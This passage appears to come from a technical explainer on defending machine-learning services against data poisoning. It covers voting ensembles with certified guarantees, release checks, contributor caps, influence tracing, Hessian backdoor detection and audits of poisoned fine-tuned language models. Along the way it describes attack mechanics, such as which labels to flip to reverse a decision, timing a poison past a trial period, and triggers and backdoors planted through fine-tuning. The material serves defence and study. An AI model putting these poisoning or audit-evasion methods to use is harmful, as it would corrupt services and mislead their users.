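| CIFAR-10 | added or removed examples | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
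| CIFAR-10 | changed labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | changed labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| MNIST | added or removed examples | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| German traffic signs | added or removed examples | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |

With 50 models, at least half of the CIFAR-10 test photographs are safe from any single added example. But an accuracy of 70.2% is far below the 90% or more that ordinary networks reach when they train on all 50,000 photographs.

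Accuracy falls much less when the attacker can change labels but not pictures, as is the case for many hired labellers. All the models can then share features learned from all the pictures without using the labels, and only the final classifiers need separate data.

The models have to be kept completely separate. Levine and Feizi noticed that some existing code computed its normalisation constants, which rescale the pixel values, from the entire training set even when a network trained on only a small part of it. They corrected this because a single example could otherwise have slightly affected every model.

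### Improvements to the vote

A plain vote doesn't use the scores that models voting for other classes give the two leading classes. Suppose that 18 of 50 models vote for "dog", 17 vote for "cat" and the other 15 are spread evenly over three other animals. One poison example can turn a vote for "dog" into a vote for "cat" and reverse the result. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. If 13 of the 15 other models score "dog" higher than "cat", "dog" wins the second round 31–19, and one poison example can only narrow that to 30–20.

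On three image datasets, the second round raised the share of correct and certified answers by up to 4.8 percentage points over the best earlier method. That method, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), trains more models on overlapping parts of the data. In some cases, Rezaei and colleagues outperformed it with about one thirty-second of the training compute.

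The standard certificate assumes that one wrong label can reverse any model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change in each part. For extremely wide two-class networks trained with strong regularisation, the decision on a target $t$ is simply the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\, Q(t, x_i)$$

where $Q$ is the neural tangent kernel and each label $y_i$ is +1 or −1. Changing a label shifts the sum by twice that example's term, so the most effective attack changes the labels with the largest terms in favour of the current decision. If the sum is 8 and the largest terms are 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3, one change leaves 5, two leave 2.2 and three leave −0.4. No single wrong label can reverse that decision.

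In a related calculation on CIFAR-10, ten models tolerated 219 label changes for the median correctly classified photograph, while 1,000 tolerated 173. Services may therefore need far fewer models than earlier work suggested. The method covers only changed labels, not added examples, and its results are exact only for infinitely wide networks.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended voting to language models. They split 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a small model on each part. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different valid tool. Together, the models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds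 instead of 0.3 because the 500 models had to run one after another. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but would need far more hardware.

Longer text is harder to protect because one changed word can affect everything after it. In a test with 20 models tuned on people's preferences between replies, the two-round vote certified the first token of every response against one poison example, but the certified stretch averaged only about eight tokens.

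Voting also works badly when there is too little data to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studied networks that classify linked items, where labels and links are both scarce. When an attacker could poison both, the data could typically be divided into only about ten parts, and hardly any correct answers were certified against even one poisoned label or link.

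### Checks before release

A service can test each new model on trusted data, meaning examples that outsiders could not have supplied or altered. This catches general sabotage, but a change to one target can easily go unnoticed in the average accuracy. In a test set of 10,000 emails, one extra error lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which is less than the usual difference between two training runs on identical data. The target usually won't even be in the test set. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that this makes targeted attacks harder to detect than sabotage.

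Comparing the new model's individual decisions with the previous model's reveals changes that don't show up in average accuracy. Suppose both models get 95% of the 10,000 emails right, but the new one gets 200 wrong that the old one got right, and gets another 200 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy is the same, but 400 decisions have changed, and a reviewer could check the 200 new errors by hand. The service can also keep a list of the most important inputs, such as genuine messages from banks, and refuse to release any model that gets one of them wrong.

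To cover inputs nobody thought to list, the service can run the new model alongside the current one on live traffic for a trial period and act only on the current model's answers. This would reveal a reversed decision only if the target input arrives during the trial, and a spammer who has already written the target email can wait until the trial is over. The current model may already be poisoned too, so the service should keep an older, trusted model for comparison.

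### Contributor caps, records and rollback

A cap on how many examples each contributor may submit doesn't stop a single poison example, but it slows repeated attempts. With a cap of one example per account per week, an attacker would need 14 accounts, or 14 weeks with one account, to make the 14 attempts that gave a better-than-even chance against the earlier filter.

Caps also help the other defences. An attacker who submits many examples could reach many of the voting models, but a service can assign all of an account's examples to the same part of the training data, so that they reach only one model. With differential privacy, the service can clip each contributor's combined gradient, so that the guarantee covers all of that contributor's examples. Neither measure works against someone who can create accounts freely.

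If a service records who submitted each example and which model versions trained on it, it can find the attacker's other submissions and identify the affected versions. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation describes as a rough note, proposes tamper-proof records of all training data, audits of the trained model and safeguards against swapping a deployed model for another. The note is about attackers who plant secret loyalties in far more capable AI systems, but the same records would help with a single mislabelled example.

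Rollback, or restoring an earlier version of the model, is the fastest repair, but it discards everything the model has since learned from honest users. At one version every five hours, the pace Cursor described, a service that discovers the problem after a week would have to go back more than 30 versions. The service also has to delete the poison example from the dataset before it trains again.

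### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

If a user reports a suspicious answer, the service can use influence estimates to look for the training examples behind it. Hammoudeh and Lowd found in 2022 that the common estimates can miss a poison example that the model has learned thoroughly. These estimates multiply gradients, and an example that the model already fits well has a very small gradient.

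Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. For a training example $z$ and a suspicious input $t$, paired with the label the model gave it, they compute

$$\text{GAS}(z,t) = \sum_s \frac{\eta_s}{B} \cdot \frac{\langle \nabla_w L(z; w_s),\, \nabla_w L(t; w_s)\rangle}{\|\nabla_w L(z; w_s)\|\;\|\nabla_w L(t; w_s)\|}$$

where the sum runs over saved versions of the weights, $w_s$, and $\eta_s$ is the learning rate at each. Suppose an honest example's gradient has a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient of the suspicious input, while the poison example's gradient has a length of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.9. Without the correction, the honest example scores 1 and the poison 0.45, both multiplied by the length of the suspicious input's gradient. With it, the poison scores nine times as high as the honest example.

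The corrected estimate often found all of the poison without flagging any clean examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd also used it to find unreported targets by looking for inputs with an unusual number of highly influential training examples. A lone poison example would produce a much weaker signal, since a rare clean input may also depend on a single training example. The method requires the training data, saved copies of the model's weights, and a gradient for every training example at each saved copy.

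### Looking for poison in the finished model

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, look for backdoors in the finished model's Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian with respect to the weights is a poor guide. In linear regression it depends only on the training inputs, so a wrong label on an existing input doesn't change it. The Hessian with respect to the input, which measures how the loss curves as the pixels change, is more useful because a backdoor can add an unusually large eigenvalue (a measure of curvature in one direction) in the trigger's direction.

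Under simplifying assumptions, they estimate the size of that eigenvalue as

$$\lambda = \frac{2\,\delta L}{\alpha^2 m}$$

where $\delta L$ is the change in loss that the trigger causes, $m$ is the number of pixels it alters and $\alpha$ is how much it alters each one. If $\delta L$ is 9 and $\alpha$ is 1, a trigger of four pixels gives an eigenvalue of 4.5, but one of 400 pixels gives only 0.045. Their experiments concern triggers planted in a fraction of the training data, and they call their detection algorithm preliminary. An attack on one target without a trigger needn't leave any such direction to find.

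*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) presents a method for auditing fine-tuned language models without access to their weights or training data. The paper studies attacks on whole tasks, such as making a model mention Guatemala in nearly every short verse it writes. The audit compares the fine-tuned model with the original on 141 tasks and selects the three on which their next-token probabilities differ most. For each task selected, it samples 90 responses from both models. It raises an alarm if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original's.

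The audit was tested on 108 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poison examples. It identified the right task for 56 of them, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack had worked well. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Sampling the fine-tuned model's responses took about 2.3 minutes per task on one high-end graphics processor.

The audit needs a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. When Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea removed that task from the list, it passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. The audit also searches for content that recurs across many responses, so it would probably miss one mislabelled example that changes the answer to a single question.

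### Guarantees, assumptions and costs

Only differential privacy and voting guarantee anything about the finished model's answers.

| Defence | Guarantee against one poison example | Main assumption | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | a limit on its push in each step | the service clips every example separately | slower learning from difficult honest examples |
| Differential privacy | a limit on the probability of any result | the attacker controls very few examples | accuracy, especially on rare inputs |
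| Voting | the same answer if the margin is wide enough | each example reaches only one model | accuracy, and running many models |
| Release controls | none | the checks include the target | staff time and slower releases |
| Tracing and audits | none | someone suspects an answer, or the damage follows a pattern | extra computation for every investigation |

Voting may add the least computing in services that train only the last layer of a public network, which is also where a single example is most dangerous. Fifty separate last layers would take little more computing than one, because the frozen network has to process each input only once. Submissions can't change the frozen network, so the guarantee would cover added examples as well as changed labels.

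The loss of accuracy could also be small. In Levine and Feizi's test with changed labels, 50 classifiers on shared features together reached 90.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while individually they averaged 89.1%. But each of those classifiers had about 1,000 photographs. Dividing Shafahi and colleagues' 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish among 50 classifiers would leave only 36 for each, so a customer with a dataset that small would have to use fewer models and accept a narrower margin.
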